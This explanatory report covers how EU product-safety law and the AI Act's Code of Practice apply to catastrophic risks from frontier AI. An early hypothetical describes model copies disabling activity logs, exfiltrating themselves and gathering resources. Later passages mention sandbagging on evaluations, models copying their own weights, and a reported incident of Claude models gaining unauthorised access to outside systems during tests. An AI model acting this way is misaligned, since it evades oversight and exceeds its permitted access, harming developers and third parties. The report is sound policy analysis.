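# EU product-safety regulation and catastrophic risks from frontier AI

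## What is EU product-safety law, and how did frontier AI come under it?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and binds companies in all 27 member states and foreign companies that supply AI there. Most of it follows the pattern of EU product-safety law, which sets the requirements that products such as toys and machine tools must meet before they go on sale. Late in the drafting, lawmakers added a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many different systems. People in the field call the most capable of these "frontier models", though the Act has no such category.

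Frontier models could cause catastrophe, meaning mass death or comparable damage, by two main routes. One is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Suppose a company sets several thousand copies of a new model, which it has not released or sold, to work on the company's own research. Training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, and in the process it developed a tendency to remove obstacles to finishing them. Some copies switch off the software that logs their activity and transfer themselves to rented computers outside the company. By the time the engineers notice, they cannot find every copy, and the missing ones are still acquiring money and computing power.

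The other route is weapons misuse, the deliberate use of AI to make or deploy chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons. For example, a small group with some laboratory training might try to grow a dangerous pathogen. Published papers give the group an outline, but its cultures keep failing. It asks a chatbot about each failure in turn, phrasing the questions like coursework, and gets answers as good as an experienced colleague's. In this case the model has no fault in the usual sense, because it does what its users ask.

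### From drawing board to recall: an industrial press

The EU's common system for product-safety law is the New Legislative Framework. According to the European Commission, the EU's executive, it consists of a 2008 regulation on accrediting the bodies that test products, a 2008 decision that serves as a template for later product laws, and a 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The template matters most because lawmakers copy its standard provisions into each new product law. The law firm Cooley's *Proposed revision of EU's New Legislative Framework for CE-marked products* (2025) counts 30 legal acts that follow the template. The accountancy body ICAEW's *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022) lists the goods that need a CE mark, which include machinery, toys, pressure equipment and drones.

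A hydraulic press that stamps metal panels is a good example, since it can easily crush a hand. Its rules are in the Machinery Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2023). According to the safety-equipment maker Pilz (2023), this regulation replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. The directive already works in much the same way.

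The manufacturer starts from the essential requirements, a list of health and safety goals in an annex to the regulation. The press must be safe when its owner installs and maintains it properly, both in its intended use and under conditions the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. The requirements are deliberately broad. The European Commission (2021) described them as technology-neutral in a memorandum on machinery law, which means manufacturers can choose the technical means of meeting them.

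Harmonised standards set technical details, such as how far a light curtain must stand from a press's moving die. The Commission asks one of three European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) to write each standard. These are private organisations, as *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* points out, though EU law governs them. If a manufacturer follows the standard, its press is presumed to meet the law. The manufacturer may choose another design, but must then show that it meets the law without the help of that presumption.

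The press then undergoes a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the essential requirements. The manufacturer draws up technical documentation and either runs the procedure itself or has an outside body run it. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, the regulation's annexes contain several procedures, from "internal production control", in which the manufacturer checks its own work, to type-examination and full quality assurance. Many product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it has applied harmonised standards to all the relevant requirements.

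The regulation prescribes particular procedures for categories of machinery with a serious inherent potential for harm. The Commission decides which categories these are by weighing the probability and severity of harm. The evidence it must consider is mostly about things that have already gone wrong: known accidents and near misses, defects that inspectors have found, and injury data for at least the preceding four years. The Commission can also put a category under the stricter of two sets of procedures when the technology is so new that the methods for assessing its risk are uncertain.

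If the press passes, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the machine and may then place it on the market. "Placing on the market" means first making a product available in the EU, for payment or free of charge, and usually triggers the duties. A firm that builds a press and uses it in its own factory also counts as a manufacturer.

The manufacturer's duties continue after the sale. It must keep the documentation for at least ten years and hand over relevant source code if an authority needs it to check compliance. If the manufacturer has reason to believe the press breaks the rules, it must fix the fault, withdraw the press from the supply chain or recall machines that customers already have. If the press is dangerous, the manufacturer must also tell the national authorities at once. Those authorities also carry out market surveillance, in which they inspect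 products already on sale and can demand corrections.

In practice, this last stage, market surveillance, is limited. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before, and that the Commission calls the level of surveillance "insufficient". Standards also arrive slowly. The briefing cites a 2022 Commission evaluation, which found that the framework concentrates on the moment when a product first reaches the market. The evaluation was concerned with recycled and repaired goods, but the problem is greater for AI models because developers can keep changing them after release. The Commission scheduled a revision of the framework and the laws on standards and market surveillance for the third quarter of 2026.

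### Why the EU legislates through the market

The EU has only the powers that its member states have given it by treaty, and these include no general power to keep people safe. It has built its product-safety law on its power to harmonise national laws so that goods can move freely, under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The 2008 template decision, for instance, cites that article's predecessor (EU Monitor, *Decision 768/2008/EC on a common framework for the marketing of products*, 2008).

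If France and Poland each had their own rules on guards and emergency stops, the maker of the press would have to build two versions. A single EU rule removes that obstacle, but it has to set a high level of protection because no member state may then keep out a press that complies. The law therefore aims at both free movement and safety. Kaminski and Selbst note that many subjects now count as regulation of the internal market, so the EU's reach has grown in a way similar to the US federal government's under the Commerce Clause. The AI Act, too, rests on Article 114, and also on Article 16, which covers the protection of personal data.

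The EU treaties limit this growth by leaving national security solely to each member state, along with most responsibility for policing and internal security. The Machinery Regulation therefore excludes weapons and machines specially designed for military or police purposes, and the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. This division is awkward for dealing with the misuse of AI for weapons, because the EU can regulate the company that supplies a chatbot, but the intelligence services and armed forces that know most about weapons programmes answer to national governments.

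### The 2021 proposal: sorting AI by its intended use

The Commission set out its approach to AI in a White Paper in February 2020 and proposed the Act in April 2021. It planned to regulate AI systems like other products, with stricter rules for more dangerous uses. Whether an application counted as high-risk would depend on its sector and its maker's intended use. Software that sorts job applications would face strict rules, while a spam filter using the same statistical technique would face almost none.

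In their present form the tiers, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes them, are these:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans nine practices outright, among them social scoring and, from December 2026, apps that generate non-consensual intimate images.
- **High risk.** This tier covers AI that acts as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, and AI for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure.
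- **Limited risk.** Chatbots and similar systems carry transparency duties. Users must know, for example, that they are dealing with a machine.
- **Minimal risk.** Everything else is largely free of duties.

Most of the Act's detail concerns the high-risk tier, where its origins in machinery law are clearest. The provider, meaning the company that develops such a system and supplies it under its own name, has the role that the press manufacturer has in machinery law. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) lists what the provider needs: a risk-management system, control over data quality, documentation, logs, human oversight, and adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A conformity assessment follows, then monitoring once the system is in use. Harmonised standards are meant to fill in the detail. Kaminski and Selbst call the result a "legal exoskeleton", meaning hard law around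 a soft interior of technical standards.

All of this assumes that a system has an intended purpose. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, argue that this assumption was out of date before the Commission published its proposal. In June 2020 OpenAI had released GPT-3, then one of the best language models, which had no specific purpose. They trace the assumption to controversies over AI in the previous decade. The best known concerned COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that it was biased against Black defendants. Cases like this suggested that AI was a statistical tool and that harm came from bad data.

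The drafts partly support them. In 2018 the Commission defined AI as systems that act with some autonomy to achieve goals. By 2021 its definition referred to software that works towards "human-defined objectives", which hardly covers a system whose goals its makers did not choose. Lawmakers corrected this in the final Act, which refers to "varying levels of autonomy" and to objectives that may be implicit. However, the Act's risk tiers still depend on a system's intended use.

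### ChatGPT and the general-purpose chapter

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while the Act still needed the agreement of the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the national governments. By January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. The Council's text of December 2022 already contained a short section on general-purpose AI systems, which left the detail to a later measure, so the popular account that the EU added rules for general-purpose AI purely in reaction to ChatGPT is slightly too simple. But ChatGPT did turn general-purpose AI from a side issue into one of the most controversial parts of the negotiation.

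Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 went furthest. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes it as the first draft to take full account of the new models. The position defined "foundation models" as large models that can be adapted to many tasks, and required their developers to look for risks early, test more thoroughly and document the results. The reasoning was that a flaw in the underlying model would pass into every product built on it. Parliament also wanted fundamental rights to weigh more heavily throughout the law.

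Several governments resisted Parliament's position that autumn in the "trilogues", the informal talks in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle a common text. Gstrein and colleagues name France, Germany, Italy and Spain among them. In a joint paper in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that the law should regulate applications of AI and leave foundation models to codes of conduct. They said binding rules for models would hold back European developers. Spain also held the rotating presidency of the Council, so it negotiated for all the governments.

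The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after about 36 hours of talks. "Systemic risk" took on its present role in these last months. Parliament's June text had applied its core duties to all foundation models. The deal dropped the term "foundation model" and divided general-purpose models into two classes. Providers of ordinary models mainly have to document them and share information, while providers of models "with systemic risk" must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers. Parliament thus got binding model-level duties, while the reluctant governments got a narrow systemic-risk class and a large role for a voluntary code of practice in spelling out the duties.

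Trilogues take place behind closed doors, so the published texts show the result more clearly than who argued for which words. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, already required the very largest platforms to assess "systemic risks", and the AI Act's two-class design for AI models closely resembles it. Experts on AI policy also used the phrase, though not always for catastrophes. In a 2023 report that Gstrein and colleagues summarise, Maham and Küspert called risks such as the concentration of power in a few companies "systemic" and put malicious use in a separate category. The AI Act uses the term differently, for large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.

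The late addition fits awkwardly into the Act. Boine and Rolnick, writing during the trilogues, compared it to fitting a square peg into a round hole. Gstrein and colleagues call the finished Act a hybrid, mostly product safety with some protection of fundamental rights. The awkward fit matters in practice because the Act now regulates two different things, models and the systems built on them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a company builds a recruitment agent on another firm's model, the model falls under the general-purpose chapter and the agent under the high-risk rules, with a different company answerable for each.

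### Into force, and partly postponed

Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed in May. Its parts were to take effect in stages.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans begin to apply |
| July 2025 | Publication of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models |
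| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes amendments, the "Digital Omnibus on AI" |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and Council agree on the amendments |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce the general-purpose duties begin |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI-generated intimate images without consent, and on child sexual abuse material, begins to apply |

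The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules, most of which had been due on 2 August 2026. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. According to the official text, reproduced in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules were postponed because the technical standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were all behind schedule. Nannini and colleagues found that in early 2026 only one of the seven main standards had been through public consultation and the others were still working drafts.

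The amendments treated machinery differently, removing it from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. If the press has an AI system that stops the die when it detects a hand, the requirements for that system will come through the Machinery Regulation, to which the Commission must add matching rules by August 2028.

The amendments did not change the starting date of the duties on providers of general-purpose models. The official reasons for delay were also weaker for these duties, because a Code of Practice had been finished in July 2025 and providers did not need to wait for harmonised standards. So as of December 2026, the requirements modelled most closely on machinery law do not yet bind the provider of any high-risk AI system, while the chapter that covers frontier developers, which departs from that model, has applied for sixteen months.

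## What must developers of the most capable models do, and how much of it is product-safety law?

The chapter on general-purpose models contains two layers of duties. The lower one, Article 53, applies to every provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the provider must document how it trained and tested the model and show the authorities this documentation on request. It must also tell companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) made public, are exempt from the duties to document the model and inform those companies, unless the model poses systemic risk. According to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose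 AI models* (2024), a provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

Most of this is disclosure. The duties that bear on catastrophe are in *Article 55*, which binds only providers of models with systemic risk. They have to:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm;
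- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether these come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

The article contains little more than that and does not specify how low the risk has to be, what counts as adequate, or who should do the testing. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that a duty to "assess and mitigate" leaves a developer unsure what to do in practice. Machinery law is broad too, but a press manufacturer can turn to detailed standards. For frontier models, lawmakers chose the code of practice instead.

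### How the Code came about

Article 56 gave the AI Office the job of getting codes of practice written by 2 May 2025. It also allowed the Commission to set common rules itself if no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025. The Commission published the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the first deadline but before the second. Of its three chapters, those on transparency and copyright deal with Article 53, and the one on safety and security deals with Article 55. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, then confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

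Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the Safety and Security chapter over nine months. The finished chapter, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments and breaks each into "measures". In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would ever need the chapter.

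The Code is voluntary, but developers must meet the duties it covers. Companies whose models were already on the market when those duties began to apply have until 2 August 2027 to make the models comply, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### One model through the risk cycle

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is close to finishing a new model, which it plans to release in the EU in the spring. The model is far better at biology than its predecessor, and some staff suspect it could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen.

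The company first needs a Safety and Security Framework, its standing plan for managing the risks of all its models. For each major risk, the framework defines tiers, describes the safeguards each tier requires, and estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has already reached. It must also state whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead with a model. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before it places the model on the market, and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

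The tiers have to be measurable, be defined by what a model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. Suppose the company sets three for biology. In the lowest, the model helps a novice no more than a search engine would. A model reaches the second when it triples the share of novices who can complete harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. In the third, novices with the model perform as well as trained virologists. The company promises not to release a model in the second tier without strong safeguards against misuse, and not to release one in the third tier at all.

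Every signatory must next identify risks, by examining a short list that includes biological weapons and loss of control and by searching systematically for others. It writes scenarios for each risk. For biological weapons, one scenario might involve a man with two years of undergraduate biology who spends three months asking the model why his cultures keep dying.

The analysis is the longest stage. The company gathers information that does not depend on its own model, for instance by reading the scientific literature, interviewing experts and checking what rival models can already do, and then evaluates the model itself. Testers have to be at least as good at getting dangerous help from the model as the people who might misuse it, which in practice means further training, better tools and a version with few or no safeguards. They also have to guard against sandbagging, where a model does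 worse on a test than it could. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

One of these evaluations could be an uplift study, an experiment that measures how much a model adds to what people can do without it. For example, the company might recruit 160 novices and give half of them the internet and the other half the internet plus the model. If 10 of the 80 people in the first group finish the laboratory tasks and 18 of the 80 in the second group do, the model has multiplied the success rate by 1.8.

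A result like this measures capability. To assess the risk, the company has to model the path from a user's first question to an outbreak, then estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability, a cell in a risk matrix, or a single word such as "moderate".

Outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier "safe reference model". Models already on the market before July 2025 can serve as safe references even if they never went through the Code's process, provided the company knows the model well and has no reason to think it unsafe. This exception matters less each month at the frontier, where new models easily outscore those of early 2025. The second exception is for a company that has looked for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business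 days, and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### Where the company draws its own line

The company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. Its second tier starts at a tripling, and the study found a factor of 1.8. Before comparing the two, the company must add a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model, capabilities can improve after testing, and safeguards can fail. It decides to treat any factor above 2.5 as a tripling. Because 1.8 is still below 2.5, the company judges the risk acceptable and prepares for release.

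A rival might build an identical model and obtain identical results. If the rival's second tier starts at a doubling and its margin lowers the threshold to 1.5, its model exceeds that threshold at 1.8, and the rival must reduce the risk before releasing it.

Both companies could be following the Code. The Code sets no figure for acceptable risk, in biology or anywhere else. Each signatory defines its own criteria and margin and justifies them in writing. Both must be "appropriate", which the glossary ties to the purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, so the AI Office could tell the first company that a tripling is far too lax. But it would have to win that argument case by case, because neither the Act nor the Code gives a number.

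The rival moves on to mitigation. It can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter what users type and what the model answers, or restrict the biology functions to laboratories it has vetted. The safeguards must withstand attempts to get around them and suit the way the company distributes the model. If the rival publishes the weights, for example, users can train the refusals away, and filters on the company's own servers will not help. After mitigation, the rival identifies and analyses the risks again and makes a new decision. If only 11 of 80 novices now finish the tasks with the model's help, and testers who spend weeks attacking the safeguards seldom get through, the rival can go ahead.

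Thieves who copied a model's weights could run it without most of these safeguards, so the Code has a separate commitment on security. The company names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and good attack infrastructure. Samwald and colleagues count AI models among the possible insiders. A model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company would therefore count as a hostile insider, and the listed countermeasures include sandboxes, which isolate a running model from other systems. The minimum does not name foreign intelligence services, so a company has to plan for them only if it expects them to attack, as developers of the most capable models surely should. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than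 one whose weights anyone can download.

### What reaches the AI Office, and when

Before release, the company writes a Model Report. It explains in detail why the risks are acceptable, under what conditions that reasoning would fail, and how the company decided to proceed. It also contains the evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, any outside evaluators' reports, and an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

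The company sends the report to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full version up to 15 business days later, provided that it sends an interim report without delay. The AI Office can object, and it has had powers to investigate and fine since August 2026, but the Code does not require the company to wait for its approval before releasing the model.

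After release, the company keeps monitoring. For its most capable models it has to update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, and it has to do so sooner if something undermines the original reasoning. Serious incidents have fixed deadlines, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| Kind of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
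| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

Updates follow at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the company resolving the incident. In the pathogen case, these reports may come too late to help. If police find chat logs in the flat of a man who has infected himself and others, the company has 15 days from learning of it to report it, or ten if someone has died. A more useful warning would have come earlier, when an account holder got halfway and gave up. The Code calls such an event a near miss and sets no separate deadline for reporting one. A near miss can oblige the company to revise its Model Report, which then goes to the AI Office, so the office does get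 the information, but more slowly.

The Code also commits companies to divide responsibility for risk within their own organisation. Someone has to be responsible for managing the risk, someone else has to monitor how they do it, the board or a similar body has to oversee both, and an auditor or equivalent has to assure the board that the system works. The Code's standard way of meeting this commitment requires companies larger than mid-sized to put the monitoring under an executive who does not also run research or products. In the example, the head of research who wants a spring release could not also supervise the checks on the uplift study. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) relates these roles to best practice in other safety-critical industries and adds a checklist for companies. The Code also lists, as one sign of a healthy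 risk culture, not retaliating against staff who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

### Comparison with the law on machinery

Kaminski and Selbst describe the core of the Act as a product-safety regime for predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applicants, and write that the later general-purpose provisions "depart from this framework". Two departures are large. First, the Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems but not for general-purpose models, including frontier models. Second, the Commission supervises the providers of these models itself, through the AI Office, whereas machinery law leaves supervision to national authorities. The table compares the two regimes, using an industrial press as the example of an ordinary product.

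| Feature | The press | A model with systemic risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release as the trigger | Duties begin when the manufacturer places the press on the market or puts it to use | Duties attach to models on the EU market, though the risk work has to start during development | Kept |
| Provider responsibility | The manufacturer answers for the press | The provider answers for the model, through an EU representative if it is based abroad | Kept |
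| Self-assessment | Manufacturers often check their own presses, against requirements and standards that others wrote | The provider checks its own model, against acceptance criteria that it also wrote | Changed |
| Standards | Authorities presume that a press which follows a harmonised standard meets the law | The same presumption awaits a future standard; until then providers may rely on the Code | Changed |
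| Conformity assessment | Every press needs one before sale | None | Dropped |
| CE mark | Every press needs one before sale | None | Dropped |
| National supervision | Authorities in each member state inspect and order corrections | The AI Office supervises; national authorities receive some incident reports | Changed |

Under Article 55, only a harmonised standard brings a "presumption of conformity", a point in the row on standards that commentators often get wrong. CSET and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) both wrote that companies which follow the Code gain this presumption. In fact, providers may only "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, which is weaker, and the chapter's opening states that adherence is not conclusive evidence. The difference is smaller in practice, because in its invitation to sign, the European Commission (2025) promised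 to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code. Still, a signatory with weak risk criteria has less legal protection than a press manufacturer who has followed the standard on light curtains.

Critics who say the Act treats frontier AI as just another product are therefore about half right, because they are correct about who bears the duties and what triggers them. The chapter applies to a company because it supplies a model on the EU market, just as machinery law applies to a manufacturer because it supplies presses. Any weakness in using the market as a trigger also affects the regulation of frontier models, including the difficulty of applying the law to a model that a company has built but not released.

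The AI Office mostly examines how a company manages risk, including whether it looked for the right dangers, tested hard enough, followed its own criteria and put someone independent in charge of monitoring. A product inspector examines the product itself, for example by measuring how far a press's light curtain stands from the die. It is therefore wrong to describe the AI Office's work as product inspection. It is closer to the supervision of banks or chemical plants, where the operator has to run a risk-management system and defend it. Objections to CE marks, or to the slow progress of the standards for high-risk systems, have little force against this part of the Act.

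The change also has a drawback, because the drafters removed the requirement for outside approval before sale and did not replace it. For the most dangerous categories of machinery, the law requires an outside body to take part in the assessment before sale, and a manufacturer who cannot satisfy that body cannot lawfully sell the machine. A frontier developer needs no such approval. Outside evaluators test its model under the Code, but they only report what they find, and the company decides whether to release it. In this respect, EU law puts a stronger check on some dangerous machines than on a model that might help someone cause an epidemic. A conformity assessment would not automatically be better, since an assessor needs definite criteria, and nobody has yet written a convincing test of whether a model is safe enough.

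Kaminski and Selbst's image of a legal exoskeleton fits the frontier chapter if a third layer is added. A press manufacturer works under a law and a standard, both written by others, whereas a frontier developer works under the Act, the Code and a framework it writes itself. That framework contains the number that determines whether a model goes on sale.

### Signatories and refusers

As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) put the first group at about 26, so the list has since shrunk. The total is a poor guide to how many companies the safety chapter covers. Many of the 21 are smaller firms such as Fastweb and Pleias, and if the drafters'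 estimate of 5 to 15 frontier providers is roughly right, the chapter is irrelevant to a good share of its signatories.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that matters for catastrophic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that opts out of a chapter loses the easier route to compliance with that chapter's duties, so xAI has to prove another way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

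Meta said in July 2025, before the Commission published the first list of signatories, that it would not sign any part of the Code. Its models were arguably behind the leaders at that time. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, which its chief AI officer described as equal to ChatGPT and Claude at coding and at financial and legal work (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). Meta published no benchmark results to support this. If the claim is even roughly true, one of the developers at the frontier is outside the Code. None of the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, is on the Commission's list either.

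The Act's open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. If Muse Wonder is such a model and Meta supplies it in the EU, Meta has the full set of duties whether or not it publishes the weights. Constantin also suggested that Meta's duties depend on whether it publishes them, but that would be true only for an ordinary general-purpose model.

A provider that has not signed the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Act does not specify these means. A company could submit its own safety policy, its test results and an argument that together they achieve what Article 55 requires. CSET expects the Code to guide how much depth and rigour the Commission looks for, which seems right, since officials have no other detailed standard. But a non-signatory has not committed to the Code's specific measures, and Article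 55 does not contain a two-day deadline, require six-monthly updates or mention independent evaluators. Meta could test its models entirely in-house and argue that this is enough. If the Commission disagreed, it would have to explain why.

In July 2026, days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Other signatories have a similar incentive to show alignment, because the Commission will judge them against the Code's measures.

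### Stricter than before, but still self-judged

When the Code was published, it required more than any leading developer was doing. Henry Papadatos, who wrote the AI Frontiers article and had given feedback on the Code's drafts, compared it with the companies' own safety policies in July 2025. None covered all four risks that developers must address under the Code. Anthropic's policy did not cover cyberattacks comprehensively and omitted manipulation, and Meta's omitted loss of control. The companies tested models' capabilities against thresholds, but they rarely traced how a capability would lead to harm or estimated how probable the harm was, both of which the Code requires.

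CSET reached a similar verdict and cited earlier reviews of the industry. One found that fewer than half of the firms it examined reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Almost no companies had defined what level of risk they would accept, so they could decide this when they most wanted to release a model. The Code requires them to set their risk tiers in advance, which CSET considered a real constraint even though the companies choose the tiers themselves.

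A company's own risk limit constrains it, though less than CSET implied. Signatories may revise their frameworks, and must do so when circumstances change. A company whose new model slightly exceeds its limit could raise the limit. It would have to record the change in a log, explain it and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. This would embarrass the company only if officials read the log closely.

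The public would probably not see the episode. Papadatos counted public summaries of frameworks and model reports among the Code's advances. CSET was more sceptical, and the Code's wording supports that view, because companies must publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk and may remove commercially sensitive information. Outside researchers may therefore be unable to compare companies' biology thresholds and identify a lax one.

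Papadatos accepted that companies keep wide discretion and argued that regulators should eventually set the thresholds, as they do in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. A similar rule for AI might cap the yearly probability that a model contributes to an epidemic, and the two companies in the example would then have to meet the same limit.

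It is difficult to show that a model meets such a threshold. Aircraft engineers have long accident records and know the failure rates of most components. Nobody has comparable data on novices using chatbots, and an estimate of the probability of an epidemic based on an uplift study could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Papadatos conceded that regulators cannot yet write such thresholds for every risk. But the same uncertainty affects the thresholds that companies set now, and companies have a commercial interest in where those thresholds fall. A regulator could begin more modestly, by requiring a common uplift test and setting a limit on the result. The limit would still be a matter of judgement, but the regulator would set it instead of the developers, and it would be the same for all of them.

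A common line would also depend on honest measurement. In November 2026 three non-profit organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and by researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to the EU's heads of government. They pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for instance on computing power and evaluation results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Under the Code, the AI Office can ask a signatory for many more samples from an evaluation than the five in the Model Report, and can compare the company's account with any outside evaluators' reports that the company has included. But the Office would need its own laboratories and specialist staff to repeat an uplift study with 160 novices, or to find out whether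 the company's testers really tried to elicit the model's most dangerous capabilities.

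## Do the assumptions behind product-safety law hold for loss of control and weapons misuse?

EU product-safety law leaves most of the work to manufacturers, and the general-purpose chapter leaves even more of it to frontier developers. That is sensible only if certain things are true of the product. No statute lists them, but machinery law relies on five:

- the maker understands the product better than anyone else;
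- the product's intended purpose limits the ways it can do harm;
- tests before sale reveal the hazards;
- a standard can describe what a safe product is;
- the maker can withdraw a product that turns out to be faulty.

All five assumptions are roughly true of an industrial press. They fit a frontier model less well, and how well some of them fit depends on whether the risk is loss of control or weapons misuse.

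### What the maker knows

The engineers who design a press choose every part of it, so they can calculate the force of the die from the drawings, test the brake on its own and trace an accident to a worn valve. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) explains that engineers can check conventional software component by component, in much the same way. The paper compares machine-learning systems to the human body, because developers train them rather than design them by hand and must then experiment to find out what they do. For this reason, the software part of IEC 61508, an international standard on the safety of electronic systems, recommends against using AI where safety is critical.

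In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts to find these cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search missed a fourth incident, from January. It came to light after staff collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, noticed in August that the search had skipped one set. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic already had the complete record of the January incident, whereas a press manufacturer might never hear of an accident in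 a customer's factory.

Outsiders, however, could hardly have found the incident without the company's records. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a similar case for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. They had Anthropic's help and the model's full written reasoning, but not enough information about its training to explain its behaviour with confidence. The provider knows more than anyone else, so the law is right to make it answerable, though even the provider may not know enough about its model.

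Another gap with weapons misuse is that a developer's staff may understand their model well but know little about what stops a terrorist from growing a pathogen. The Code partly addresses this by requiring outside evaluators and expert interviews.

### What the purpose rules out

A press that stamps panels can crush a hand, throw out a piece of metal or damage the hearing of people nearby. The manufacturer lists such hazards, and the press's intended purpose keeps the list short. The manufacturer rates each hazard for severity and likelihood and plots them on a grid, typically three by three or five by five. It then reduces the risks in the fixed order that Pouget and Zuhdi describe: first by changing the design, then by adding guards, and finally by warning the user.

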